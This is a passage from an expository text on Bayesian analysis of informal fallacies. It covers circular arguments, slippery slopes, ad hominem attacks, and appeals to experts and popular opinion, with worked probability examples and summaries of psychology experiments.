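(A cloud chamber is a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails.) In both arguments, the second premise interprets the evidence in a way that presupposes the conclusion. Walton thinks the type of conversation determines whether a circular argument is vicious or harmless. Corner objects that these two arguments could both answer the same question in the same conversation, yet the one about electrons seems stronger.

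Hahn, Oaksford and Corner (2005), in *Circular arguments, begging the question and the formalization of argument strength*, use Bayesian probability to separate good circular reasoning from bad. The method is to treat the interpretation as a further uncertain claim instead of taking it for granted. Let H be the hypothesis that electrons exist, I the interpretation that electrons make tracks of this kind here, and E the observation of the tracks. If H is false, I must be false too. Assuming that H affects the observation only through I, the likelihood ratio is:

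P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) = 1 + P(I | H) × [P(E | I) / P(E | not-I) − 1]

For electrons, the invented figures might be 0.80 for the probability that they would make such tracks if they existed, 0.90 for the probability of seeing the tracks if the interpretation is right, and 0.01 if it isn't. The ratio is then about 72, and a credence of 0.30 in electrons rises to 0.97. A sceptic about the Bible might put the probability that God wrote it, if God exists, at 0.50. He might put the probability that such a book would exist at 0.90 if God wrote it and 0.80 otherwise, since people have written many sacred books. The ratio is then 1.06, and a credence of 0.30 in God's existence rises to 0.31. A believer who thinks that people could hardly have written the Bible unaided would replace the 0.80 with a much lower figure and get a much higher ratio.

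In this calculation, the difference between the two arguments came from how well other explanations account for the evidence. Existing belief in electrons doesn't explain why the electron argument did better, because both hypotheses started with a prior of 0.30.

But a prior belief in electrons can influence the other figures. Someone who knew nothing about physics except this argument would have no reason to think that tracks would be 1% likely rather than 80% likely if electrons didn't exist, and might choose a low figure because he already believed in electrons. Physicists can choose a low figure for better reasons, since they have studied electric charge in other experiments and know what else leaves trails in vapour. The short argument about tracks is weak without that work.

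Mutual support also creates a risk of counting evidence twice. In the electron case, the observation raises credence in electrons, and it also raises credence in the interpretation from 0.24 to 0.97. A careless physicist might then reason that electrons almost certainly exist, so the tracks must be theirs, and that this is a further reason to believe in electrons. She would be applying the ratio of 72 to the same tracks twice.

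Geologists often date a fossil by its rock layer, and the layer partly by its fossils. The philosophical chapter *Circularity* argues that such circles can be harmless in a mature science, because the relations of support fit together consistently and settle what the science claims. A puzzle about ages shows roughly how this is possible. "Ann is as old as Ben, and Ben is as old as Ann" leaves both ages open. "Ann is twice as old as Ben, and Ben is ten years younger than Ann" also defines each age by the other, but Ann must be 20 and Ben 10.

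### Slippery slopes

A slippery slope argument is an objection to a proposal on the grounds that it would lead to something worse. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, also require that people be likely to change their minds about the bad outcome along the way. For example, someone might oppose legalising cannabis because people would get used to legal drugs and then legalise cocaine. The objection that smoking cannabis damages the lungs is an ordinary argument from consequences, since it doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind.

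*Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) uses a narrower definition, on which an argument is a distinctive slippery slope only if taking the first step commits people to the later ones, or at least leaves them with no rational way to oppose those steps. A mere chain of bad effects doesn't qualify. The definition affects what evidence a critic should look for. For an argument about commitment, she should ask whether the reasons for the first step are equally good reasons for the last, but for one about effects, she should ask what people are likely to do, whether or not they have good reasons.

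These arguments usually conclude that people should not do something. Their strength therefore depends on how bad the outcome is as well as how likely it is. Hahn and Oaksford compare the argument that legalising cannabis will increase heroin use with the argument that it will increase listening to reggae. Even if both effects were equally likely, only the first would be much of a reason to keep cannabis illegal. Bayesian decision theory multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value. For a single feared outcome B and a proposal A, the expected harm of the proposal is:

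[P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)] × badness of B

The second probability is there because the outcome might happen anyway. Suppose a voter values a proposal for voluntary identity cards at 10 points and counts compulsory cards as a loss of 100. She thinks compulsory cards have a 20% chance of being introduced if the proposal passes and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The expected harm of passing it is 0.15 × 100, or 15 points, which outweighs the 10-point benefit, so the slippery slope argument gives her a good reason to vote against it. The argument is a poor reason to predict compulsory cards, because even if the proposal passes, she should be 80% confident that they won't follow.

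Many slippery slopes have several steps, whose probabilities must be multiplied together. If each of five steps has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the chance of reaching the final outcome by that route is 0.33. With ten steps it is 0.11. This is why Hahn and Oaksford's example of a ban on automatic weapons leading to a communist state is so weak. But the probability of each step has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had happened, and a government that has taken four of them may be very likely to take the fifth.

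Corner and colleagues describe a way, suggested by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, that identity cards could become compulsory without anyone changing their mind. The table gives invented figures for three groups of voters.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Voluntary cards | No cards | Compulsory cards |
| 30% | Compulsory cards | Voluntary cards | No cards |
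| 40% | No cards | Compulsory cards | Voluntary cards |

The third group thinks a half-finished scheme wastes money. In a vote between voluntary cards and no cards, voluntary cards win 60% to 40%. In a later vote between voluntary and compulsory cards, compulsory cards win 70% to 30%. The country now has compulsory cards, which 70% of voters like less than no cards. The first group voted for voluntary cards and ended up with the result it wanted least.

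Corner and colleagues tested whether people are sensitive to how likely and how bad a slippery slope's predicted outcome is. They gave 60 psychology undergraduates four slippery slope arguments each. In one, against voluntary euthanasia, the predicted outcome was either "medical murder" or other patients feeling that their lives were less worthwhile. Comments from a medical association made the outcome seem likely or unlikely. Corner's thesis reports three similar experiments with different students and some new topics. In all four experiments, participants rated how convincing the arguments were from 0 to 10.

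| Participants | Extra points if the outcome was likelier | Extra points if the outcome was worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 undergraduates | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 76 undergraduates | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 80 undergraduates | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 97 sixth-form students | 1.2 | 0.8 |

People clearly considered both factors, but there is no good evidence that they multiplied them. If they had, likelihood would have made more difference when the outcome was very bad. Corner found no significant effect of this kind when he combined all 313 participants. The two factors did interact significantly among the sixth-form students, but in the opposite direction, with likelihood making a difference of about 1.5 points for the milder outcomes and 0.7 for the very bad ones.

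Corner also checked whether stronger arguments changed people's attitudes. Eighty students rated voluntary identity cards from 0 to 10, did some unrelated tasks, read an argument against the cards, and rated them again. Their support fell by 1.25 points when the argument predicted a likely and very bad outcome, and by 0.25 when it predicted an unlikely and milder one.

### Moving the boundary

Slippery slopes can also occur because each decision changes where people think a category ends. Corner and colleagues tested this with a story about Finland, where the government protects areas that have an unusually high number of large animal species. It had refused to protect areas with 114 and 149 species and had protected areas with 224 and 259. Participants then heard about one more protected area, which had 194 species for one group and 218 for another. They then decided whether an area with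 179 species should qualify.

When the latest protected area had 194 species, 11 of 15 people said yes. When it had 218, none of 15 did. Two other groups instead rated a slippery slope argument that protecting the latest area would lead to protecting the one with 179 species. The average rating was 4.0 when the latest area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218.

These answers fit a rule of following the most similar earlier decision, since 179 is closer to 194 than to 149 but closer to 149 than to 218. The participants may have been reasoning well, because they could learn something from each decision about what the government meant by "unusually high". Even so, the slope would still be real for someone who wanted to build houses on the land.

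In Corner's thesis, 40 students decided twice whether an area with 179 species should qualify for protection, first after the government protected an area with 218 species and again after it protected one with 194. Half of them thought it should qualify the second time, far more than at first. Another 52 students read about an island that was sorting crimes into those with sentences above and below 20 years. The argument was that if one kind of assault got a sentence below 20 years, assault with a gun would too. It scored 5.0 out of 10 when the first crime was assault with a knife, and 2.7 when it was assault without a weapon.

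Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, confirmed that arguments seem stronger when the two ends of the slope are similar, and found that people's confidence in how they had categorised the items predicted how strong they thought the argument was. These experiments show how a boundary can move in people's minds, but not how often it moves in a parliament or a court, where someone may have a strong interest in keeping it where it is.

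The philosopher David Enoch made a slippery slope argument against slippery slope arguments. He thinks people are bad at telling good ones from bad ones, so using the good ones will encourage the use of bad ones. Corner answers that participants in his experiments could tell them apart. But his materials made this fairly easy, because they usually included a relevant authority's comment on how likely the outcome was.

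Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, note that little experimental work has examined what drives slippery slope thinking. According to PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking*, researchers had ChatGPT code more than 57,000 comments from American political forums for this kind of reasoning. It was more likely to appear in conservative communities, and comments that contained it tended to get more approval from other users. These results don't indicate which side's arguments deserve more belief, because counting slippery slopes does not show whether the predictions in them were reasonable.

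### One thing after another

The friend's argument about zinc was weak because most colds end within a week anyway. The same kind of argument can be strong when the later event is rare. A woman eats cashews for the first time and breaks out in hives ten minutes later. If the chance of hives in any particular ten minutes is 1 in 10,000, and the chance after eating cashews is 1 in 2 for someone allergic to them, the likelihood ratio is 5,000. If 1 person in 1,000 has this allergy, her credence that she has it should rise to 0.83.

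Now suppose she broke out in hives ten minutes after her cousin telephoned. The hypothesis that the cousin's calls cause hives half the time would have the same likelihood ratio of 5,000. But a plausible mechanism raises a hypothesis's prior, and nobody knows of one by which a particular person's voice could cause hives. If she gives this hypothesis a prior of 1 in 10 million, the coincidence should raise its probability to only 1 in 2,000.

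The relevant base rate is how often people in the same condition improve without the remedy. People tend to take a remedy when they feel worst, and somebody at the worst point of a cold is likely to feel better soon whatever they take, so this rate may be much higher than the rate for people with colds in general. Someone who searches for a cause afterwards may also find many candidates. If the woman had eaten twenty unfamiliar foods at a buffet, her hives would still be good evidence that one of them was responsible, but not that it was the cashews.

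A sequence of events may also support a prediction without supporting the causal claim. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm, because low air pressure causes both. If the barometer has fallen before every storm for a century, that record is equally likely whether barometers cause storms or low pressure does. To find out which is true, someone would have to force the needle down on a fine day and see whether a storm followed.

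### Whose probabilities?

Critics often object that these calculations depend on priors, which differ from person to person. Hahn and colleagues see this as a strength, since writers on rhetoric have long held that an argument's force depends on its audience. People with different priors can also agree about how strong the evidence is, as the two listeners did about zinc.

The likelihood ratio does not depend on how probable the claim was, but it can depend on other priors. "Toxic" covers drugs that damage the liver within days and drugs that cause cancer after twenty years. Suppose a test catches all of the first kind and none of the second. A pharmacologist who thinks that 90% of toxic drugs act quickly will conclude that the test catches 90% of toxic drugs, while a colleague who thinks that only 10% act quickly will conclude that it catches 10%. If both start out 50% confident that a drug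 is safe, a clean result should raise the first to 90% and the second to only 51%, because they disagree about how strong the evidence is.

The objection is therefore partly right. But this disagreement is narrower than the original one, and the two pharmacologists can investigate it by checking how quickly past drugs caused harm. With slippery slopes, people who agree on every probability may still disagree about the proposal. A voter who minds compulsory identity cards half as much as the voter in the earlier example would put the expected harm at 7.5 points instead of 15, and should support the proposal.

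### Weak evidence or overstated evidence

Another objection is that an argument is fallacious when it claims more than its evidence supports, rather than whenever its evidence is weak. The friend could have said, "I took zinc and was well within a week, which is a small reason to think it works." Her evidence would still have been weak, but she would have described it accurately. The brother who concluded that his sister had coeliac disease had strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 18, but he still claimed too much, because even with that evidence the disease was only 15% likely.

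This seems a better account of what people usually mean by the charge, and it is compatible with the Bayesian calculations of how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The listener should correct an overstatement instead of discarding the evidence. The ghost argument is a fallacy on both accounts, because its premise gives almost no support and any confident conclusion overstates that support.

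The test can be hard to apply because people seldom say how confident they are. "It's safe, because nobody has found any side effects" might mean that the drug is certainly safe or that it is probably worth trying. Before calling the argument a fallacy, a critic would need to find out which of these the speaker meant and how thoroughly anyone had looked for side effects.

People can also overstate their evidence by leaving some of it out. Suppose a salesman shows a customer a study in which his product worked. If a single study has an 80% chance of a favourable result when the product works and a 5% chance when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 16. If the salesman picked the study from ten, a working product would almost certainly have given him at least one favourable result, but a useless one would have done so 40% of the time, so the ratio is only about 2.5. If the other nine studies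 found no benefit, the ten together are strong evidence that the product doesn't work, even though the salesman described his one study accurately.

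## Arguments about the speaker, experts and popular opinion

People learn most of what they know from other people, and they cannot use a report sensibly without some view of how reliable its source is. For example, a customer who reads a favourable study supplied by a salesman cannot tell from it whether he withheld nine unfavourable ones. To judge that, she has to consider his character. Yet textbooks often treat this kind of reasoning as a fallacy, and they also caution against believing something because an expert or a crowd believes it.

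### How a report becomes evidence

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann use a simple model of a source that may be unreliable. The probability that the source is reliable is *r*. A reliable source reports a claim if and only if the claim is true. An unreliable source reports it with probability *a*, whether the claim is true or false.

If the claim is true, the report could come from a reliable source or from an unreliable one that happened to make it. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source could have made it. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

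P(report | C) / P(report | not-C) = [*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [(1 − *r*)*a*]

Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 50% chance that her train is late, and a stranger on the platform tells her that it is. The table is based on the assumption that an unreliable stranger would say so half the time.

| Probability that the stranger is reliable | Likelihood ratio | Her credence that the train is late |
| --- | --- | --- |
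| 0.8 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

A stranger who is probably unreliable still provides a little evidence, and the amount depends on *a* as well as *r*. If *r* is 0.5 and the speaker would probably have made the claim anyway, like a car dealer praising a car, *a* might be 0.95 and the ratio only about 2. With the same *r*, if an unreliable speaker would hardly ever have made that particular claim, *a* might be 0.05 and the ratio would be 21.

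The report should also affect how reliable the listener thinks the stranger is. Suppose she had given the claim a credence of only 0.01 and the stranger a 0.8 chance of being reliable. After hearing him, she should raise her credence in the claim to 0.08 and lower her confidence in his reliability to 0.07.

People often report evidence for a claim as well as the claim itself, and doubts about the source limit how much that evidence should change a listener's belief. Hahn and colleagues show this with a source that has a 0.6 chance of being reliable and a listener who initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5. If the reported evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, the listener should raise that probability to 0.68. If the ratio is 99, she should raise it to 0.79. She should never go above 0.80, however strong the reported evidence, because the source may have made it up.

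### What a personal attack can do

An ad hominem argument often works by lowering the listener's estimate of *r*. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, assume that people treat a speaker as reliable until an attack makes them reconsider. They compare two cases. In one, a woman recommends investing in her own company, and a critic points out that she is a sociopath. In the other, a doctor tells a patient to give up smoking, and a critic points out that the doctor smokes. Both attacks lower *r* from 0.99 to 0.5.

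| | Before the advice | After the advice | After the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company is a good investment | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| The patient should give up smoking | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.92 |

The attack on the doctor makes much less difference because the patient already had other reasons to think that smoking was bad for her. If the critics had shown that neither speaker was reliable at all, the two credences would have returned to 0.50 and 0.80. Such an attack is an undercutting defeater for the speaker's testimony, so it gives the investor no reason to think that the company will fail.

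Writers on fallacies usually distinguish three forms of ad hominem. The examples come from an experiment in *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998).

- Abusive: someone says that Fords drive better, and the reply is that he knows nothing about cars.
- Circumstantial: someone recommends a contractor for repairing dykes, and the reply is that his father-in-law owns the company.
- Tu quoque ("you too"): someone advises a partner to eat less chocolate, and the reply is that the speaker's own stomach is getting bigger.

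If the first attack is accurate, it lowers *r*. The second mainly raises *a*, since a man might recommend his father-in-law's company whether or not it was any good. The force of a tu quoque depends on what the speaker would have done if he believed his own advice. Plenty of people know that chocolate is fattening and eat it anyway, so the fact that the speaker does too is hardly evidence about his sincerity. A financial adviser who keeps her own savings out of the fund she recommends is more worrying, because she could easily have invested in it.

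Two attacks on a speaker can have the same form but differ greatly in strength. Oaksford and Hahn discuss two examples from Alan Brinton, in which critics say that a candidate called Jones has no right to moralise about the family. One critic's reason is that someone once saw him arguing with his wife, and the other's is that he cheats on her. The second reason is clearly better. But even if Jones has no right to moralise, what he says about families may be true.

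Sometimes a claim is about the speaker's own character or conduct. For example, a man says he can be trusted with a car because he drives well, and the owner replies that he has borrowed it twice and damaged it both times. The damage is evidence that he drives badly, so it can make the owner less confident in his claim than before he spoke.

### Sources that tend to be wrong

A source's word counts against a claim only if the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. This is the case for a liar who always says the opposite of what he knows, but most dishonest people don't do that. If a dealer praises every car he sells, his praise gives a buyer no information about whether a car is good. It would count against a car if he praised bad cars more often than good ones because he was more eager to get rid of them. For example, if he praised 90% of his bad cars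 and 60% of his good ones, the likelihood ratio for a praised car being good would be 0.67, and a buyer who started with a 0.50 probability that the car was good should lower it to 0.40.

People sometimes make a similar argument about someone who merely shared a view. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) studied arguments that a policy is bad because Hitler adopted it. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes one of their experiments, in which participants read five dialogues. Four were about policies, including a smoking ban in parks, and the fifth was about whether a film was suitable for children, given that it was one of Hitler's favourites. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be that the policy was good or the film suitable.

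The researchers then asked participants what proportion of bad policies, and what proportion of good ones, they thought Hitler had been responsible for. These answers give a likelihood ratio for each topic. Predictions based on these ratios accounted for 92% of the variation in ratings between topics, and the researchers did not adjust any numbers to improve the fit.

The match is impressive, though it is based on group averages for only five topics. It suggests that participants judged the arguments in line with their beliefs about Hitler. Those beliefs could have been wrong, especially since his terrible policies come to mind more easily than his ordinary ones.

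### Fair replies and convincing ones

In pragma-dialectics, whether a personal attack is a fallacy depends on its effect on the discussion. Attacking a person for putting forward a view is a fallacy because the attack makes it harder for him to be heard. But if he cites his doctor as an authority on smoking, his opponent may legitimately question whether the doctor is an authority on it.

Van Eemeren and colleagues tested whether people without training share this judgement. They gave 92 Dutch secondary school pupils 48 short dialogues. In 36 of them, one person stated an opinion and another replied with a personal attack. In the other 12, the researchers considered the reply sound, as with the car owner's. The pupils rated how reasonable each reply was, from 1 to 7.

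In *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002), pupils rated personal attacks 3.75 on average for reasonableness and sound replies 5.29. Of the attacks, they rated abusive ones the least reasonable and tu quoque the most. They may have been objecting partly to rudeness, although the researchers had made many of the sound replies rude too. Pupils also rated attacks lower in scientific discussions than in equally formal political ones, and even tu quoque averaged only 3.66 in science.

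Oaksford and Hahn adapted some of these dialogues to ask about belief instead. Their participants were 32 psychology undergraduates at Birkbeck College in London. In each dialogue, one character had heard someone argue for a claim, such as that Fords drive better, and a second character then attacked the person who made the argument. Participants rated how convinced the first character should be after the attack, and later rated how strongly he had held his opinion before it. On average, the attack lowered credence in the claim from 0.50 to 0.37.

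| The character's opinion after hearing the argument | Credence before the attack | Credence after the attack | Starting credence in the fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly believes the claim | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Thinks it might be true | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Thinks it might be false | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Strongly believes it is false | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The last column shows the character's level of belief before he heard any argument, as estimated by Oaksford and Hahn's model. In every row, his belief after the attack was still above this level, as we would expect if the attack only weakened the testimony. But participants never rated this initial belief. Oaksford and Hahn chose the four figures to fit the eight average ratings, so the model's close fit (it accounts for 96% of the variation) is weaker support than it sounds.

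The attacks lowered belief about as much as a control reply that broke no rule of discussion. In the control, a scientist says that her research has always been honest, and a critic answers that she has twice been caught tampering with results. Oaksford and Hahn take the lack of a difference as evidence against the pragma-dialectical account. It is also a slight problem for their own account, because the tampering is evidence against the scientist's claim itself and so should lower belief more than a remark about someone's father-in-law. The experiment used only one scenario for each kind of attack, so it can't settle the matter.

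Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, again measured changes in belief and found results that did not fit pragma-dialectics. But the two groups of researchers asked different questions. A listener can think it unfair to mention the father-in-law and still have less faith in the recommendation.

In Barnes, Johnston and colleagues' *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, 439 students and 199 other adults read scientific claims accompanied by attacks on the evidence or on the scientist. Fradera (2018) reports in *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques* that some personal attacks did as much harm as criticism of the evidence, and that allegations of past misconduct did harm whether or not they were relevant to the claim. The first result may be fairly reasonable. If readers know about the evidence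 only from the scientist, they should return to roughly what they believed before, whether they learn that she invents data or that her experiment was badly designed.

### Checking the argument instead of the speaker

In his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes between trusting a person and following the person's argument. One piece of information screens off another if, once you have the first, the second makes no further difference to the probability of the claim:

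P(C | argument and speaker) = P(C | argument)

Suppose a grandmaster says that White can force checkmate in three moves. A spectator who can't see how still has good reason to believe the grandmaster. Suppose a nine-year-old boy then says the same about another position and shows the spectator the moves. Once the spectator has checked every possible reply by Black, she can be as sure of the boy's claim as of the grandmaster's, and his age would be no reason to doubt it.

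Most arguments are harder to check than a three-move checkmate. Suppose a reader finds no mistake in a long mathematical proof, and that she would miss the mistake in one invalid proof out of ten. If the author is a specialist whose proofs she expects to be valid 70% of the time, she should be 96% sure that this one is valid. She should be only 9% sure if the author is an amateur whose proofs she expects to be valid 1% of the time. The author's record matters even if she reads both proofs equally carefully, because she might have missed a mistake.

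Speakers can also choose which evidence to present. The salesman's study had a likelihood ratio of 16 if it was the only one and about 2.5 if he had picked it from ten. The customer can't tell which from reading the study. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the chance that he would have a favourable study to show her is 0.90 if the product works and about 0.23 if it doesn't, so the ratio is about 4. A rival who tells her that the salesman has hidden studies before is attacking his character, but the attack is relevant and should lower her ratio from 4 towards 2.5.

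Yudkowsky accepts that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, partly because a good authority is more likely to know about any evidence on the other side. The speaker's character matters less as the listener checks more of the argument and learns more about what the speaker left out. But many premises are testimony, like the friend's report of her recovery. The listener still depends on the speaker for those.

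Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments on how people combine the source of an argument with its content. In the first, 97 sixth-form students judged arguments such as that a drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The character making the argument had read about the results either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Both the source and the amount of evidence affected how convincing students found the argument, and they rated the combination of *Science* and fifty experiments especially highly. This is roughly what the model predicts, since extra experiments should count for less if whoever wrote the email might have invented them.

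In the second, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that a drink called FIZZ would increase their energy, before and after reading a message from a consumer watchdog or a circular email. The strongest message gave figures from scientific tests, a weaker one quoted athletes, and the weakest described the drink's bubbles and name. The source made a clear difference only when the message quoted athletes.

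Screening off explains this well for the weakest message, since anyone can see that bubbles don't supply energy, whoever mentions them. The result for the strongest message is more surprising. Readers couldn't check the figures, and an advertiser could have made them up, so the watchdog should have been more persuasive than the email. But each version had only 20 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

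### Appeals to experts

An argument from expert opinion can be very strong when *r* is high. Douglas Walton lists six questions to ask: how credible the expert is, whether the claim belongs to her field, what exactly she said, whether she is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether she has evidence. His list doesn't include a method for handling mixed answers, which are usual. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) shows how to build the questions into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts affect the probability of which others. A doubtful answer then lowers the probability of the claim instead of defeating the argument outright.

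Screening off applies to experts' credentials too. A doctor's medical degree is evidence that she understands medicine, and it matters to a patient who knows nothing else about her. It adds almost nothing for a colleague who has watched her diagnose patients for twenty years.

The question about other experts is often the most important for an outsider. Suppose a man gives a claim a credence of 0.5 and thinks each of two experts has a 0.8 chance of being reliable. If both independently endorse it, the likelihood ratio is 9 × 9, or 81, and his credence should rise to 0.99. If one endorses it and the other denies it, his credence should stay at 0.5. He should also trust each expert less, because they can't both be reliable. His probability that a given expert is reliable should fall from 0.8 to 0.44.

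### Appeals to popular opinion

The simplest appeal to popularity is that a claim is true because everybody believes it. Ervas et al. (2026) note that such arguments can also rely on unstated premises. One might be that these people are in a position to know. In Walton's example, the people of Cedar Rapids think a local lake is a good place to swim, and they have presumably swum in it.

Popular opinion can be good evidence even when individuals know very little. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

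People in real crowds seldom judge independently. Suppose five friends all tell a woman that a restaurant has closed down. Each is right about such things 60% of the time, and before they told her, she thought it 50% likely that the restaurant had closed down.

| How the friends formed their opinions | Likelihood ratio | Her credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five found out separately | 7.6 | 0.88 |
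| Two found out separately, and three repeated one of them | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| One found out, and four repeated it | 1.5 | 0.60 |

In the last case, she has heard one opinion five times. The repetition may reassure her that nobody garbled the message, but she learns nothing more about the restaurant from it.

A little copying can make a large crowd no more reliable than one person. In an example from Bernard Grofman and his co-workers, each person has a 20% chance of adopting a leader's opinion and otherwise judges alone. Everyone's own judgement, including the leader's, is right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each of the others has a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of being right, so the majority of a large crowd will almost certainly be wrong. When the leader is right, their chance is 68%, and the majority will almost certainly be right. The crowd is therefore right only 60% of the time,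 the same as the leader. If people copied the leader only 10% of the time, each would have a 54% chance of being right even when the leader was wrong, and a big enough crowd would nearly always be right.

An independent amateur can be more informative than another expert from the same school. Suppose three experts, each right 80% of the time, learned their opinion from the same teacher and always agree. Hearing one of them endorse a claim should raise a credence in it from 0.50 to 0.80, and hearing the other two should not change it. Hearing an amateur who is right 60% of the time and reached the same view independently should then raise it from 0.80 to 0.86.

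For similar reasons, discussion doesn't always improve a group's opinion. Walton treats careful deliberation as a reason to trust a group more. Discussion can correct people's mistakes, but it also makes their opinions less independent. In experiments, groups that talk before deciding often do worse than a simple combination of separate judgements.

*Informal Fallacies As Inferences To The Best Explanation* (2006) recommends treating appeals to popularity as inferences about why so many people hold a belief. Suppose many people think the lake at Cedar Rapids is pleasant. If it were filthy, swimmers would have noticed and the opinion would not have survived, so the best explanation of the opinion's popularity is that the lake is pleasant. But many people believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice because it is a familiar saying, and it would be just as familiar whether or not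 it was true.

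## When a bad argument counts against its own conclusion

A bad argument can be more informative than a familiar saying, because the speaker might have given a better argument if her claim had been true.

Suppose the friend who recommends zinc is a pharmacist. Her listener starts with a credence of 0.40 that zinc shortens colds. He thinks there is a 60% chance that she would cite a clinical trial if zinc works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. She mentions only her own recovery.

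- Likelihood ratio of the recovery, as before: 1.2.
- Likelihood ratio of her not citing a trial: 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44.
- Combined ratio: 1.2 × 0.44 = 0.53.
- Posterior credence: 0.26.

If the friend were a bus driver, he might put the chance of her citing a trial at 5% if zinc works and 1% if it doesn't. The combined ratio would then be 1.15, and his credence should rise to 0.43. The two friends give him the same argument, and he should move in opposite directions. (The calculation assumes that the friend's recovery has no effect on whether she would cite a trial.)

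### Averaging over what the speaker might have said

Guive derives the general result from the law of total probability. Let G mean that the listener hears a good argument for the claim C, and B that he hears a bad one instead. Before the speaker opens her mouth, his credence must equal the average of the two credences he might end up with, weighted by how likely each is:

P(C) = P(C | G) × P(G) + P(C | B) × P(B)

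In Guive's example, he has a credence of 0.1 that the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was intelligent. His clever friend Richard thinks it was, but defends the idea with only irrelevant evidence. Guive should then lower his credence below 0.1. His starting credence was an average of the credences he would have after hearing a good argument and after hearing a bad one, so if a good argument would raise it, a bad one must lower it.

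Yudkowsky calls this law *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrates it with a complaint that the priest Friedrich Spee made about witch trials in 1631. Spee wrote that accusers took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, and took a virtuous life as proof too, since witches pretend to be virtuous. Both can't raise the probability that she was a witch. People sometimes treat their opponents similarly, dismissing a good argument as clever rhetoric and taking a bad one as a sign that the position is indefensible. If a bad argument lowers their credence in the position, a good one should raise it.

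How far a bad argument lowers a listener's confidence in its conclusion depends on the speaker. The table gives invented figures for three advocates and a listener with a prior of 0.50. A "good" argument here is one that would convince a careful listener. There are sometimes good arguments for false claims, because evidence can be misleading.

| Advocate | Good argument if the claim is true | Good argument if it is false | Credence after a good argument | Credence after a bad one |
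| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Able | 80% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Poor | 10% | 8% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Brilliant barrister | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The able advocate gives a bad argument with probability 0.20 if the claim is true and 0.70 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.29. For the poor advocate the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.92, so a bad argument should hardly change the listener's confidence in the claim.

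The barrister can make almost anything sound convincing, so her good arguments are worth very little. When she fails, it is more of a surprise, and the listener's credence drops by a third. Rearranging the law gives the relation between the two changes:

Fall after a bad argument = rise after a good one × P(G) / P(B)

Guive says that the fall in confidence in the conclusion after a bad argument should be proportional to how likely a good argument was. More exactly, it should be proportional to the odds of hearing a good argument and to how much that argument would have raised confidence.

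The law guarantees only that failing to hear a good argument lowers credence, and a speaker can fail to give one in more than one way. Suppose a manager is wondering whether a new supplier is reliable, and a colleague who has used the supplier may speak up for it at a meeting.

| What the colleague does | Probability if the supplier is reliable | Probability if it isn't | Manager's credence, from 0.50 |
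| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a good argument | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Gives a bad argument | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Says nothing | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

If the manager missed the meeting and learned only that her colleague gave no good argument, her credence should fall to 0.36. But if she was there and heard the bad argument, it should rise to 0.57, because he would probably have said nothing if the supplier were unreliable.

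The economist Bryan Caplan overlooks this in a 2019 post on Econlib. He recommends that anyone who receives an article in favour of a claim ask whether its evidence is stronger or weaker than expected, and become less confident in the claim if it is weaker. Peter Gerdes points out an ambiguity in this advice in a comment. A study may be weaker than one would expect of a study supporting the claim, and still justify more confidence in it because one didn't expect such a study to exist yet.

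Caplan notes that silence can be worse than a bad argument. If people take silence as a sign that someone has run out of arguments, each side in a dispute has a reason to keep talking forever. His solution is to build a reputation for speaking only when one has something new to add.

### What the listener has to assume

The able advocate's bad argument counts heavily against her conclusion because the listener assumes that she would know a good argument if there were one, wants to convince him, and can say what she likes. When one of these assumptions is false, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1, and her bad argument is weaker evidence against the conclusion.

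A nervous passenger asks a flight attendant why the wings won't break off in a storm, and the attendant says that he has flown through worse. This is a bad argument, since attendants whose planes lost their wings would be unlikely to survive to report it. But nobody expects him to know how engineers test wings, so his failure to give a better argument shouldn't make the passenger more worried.

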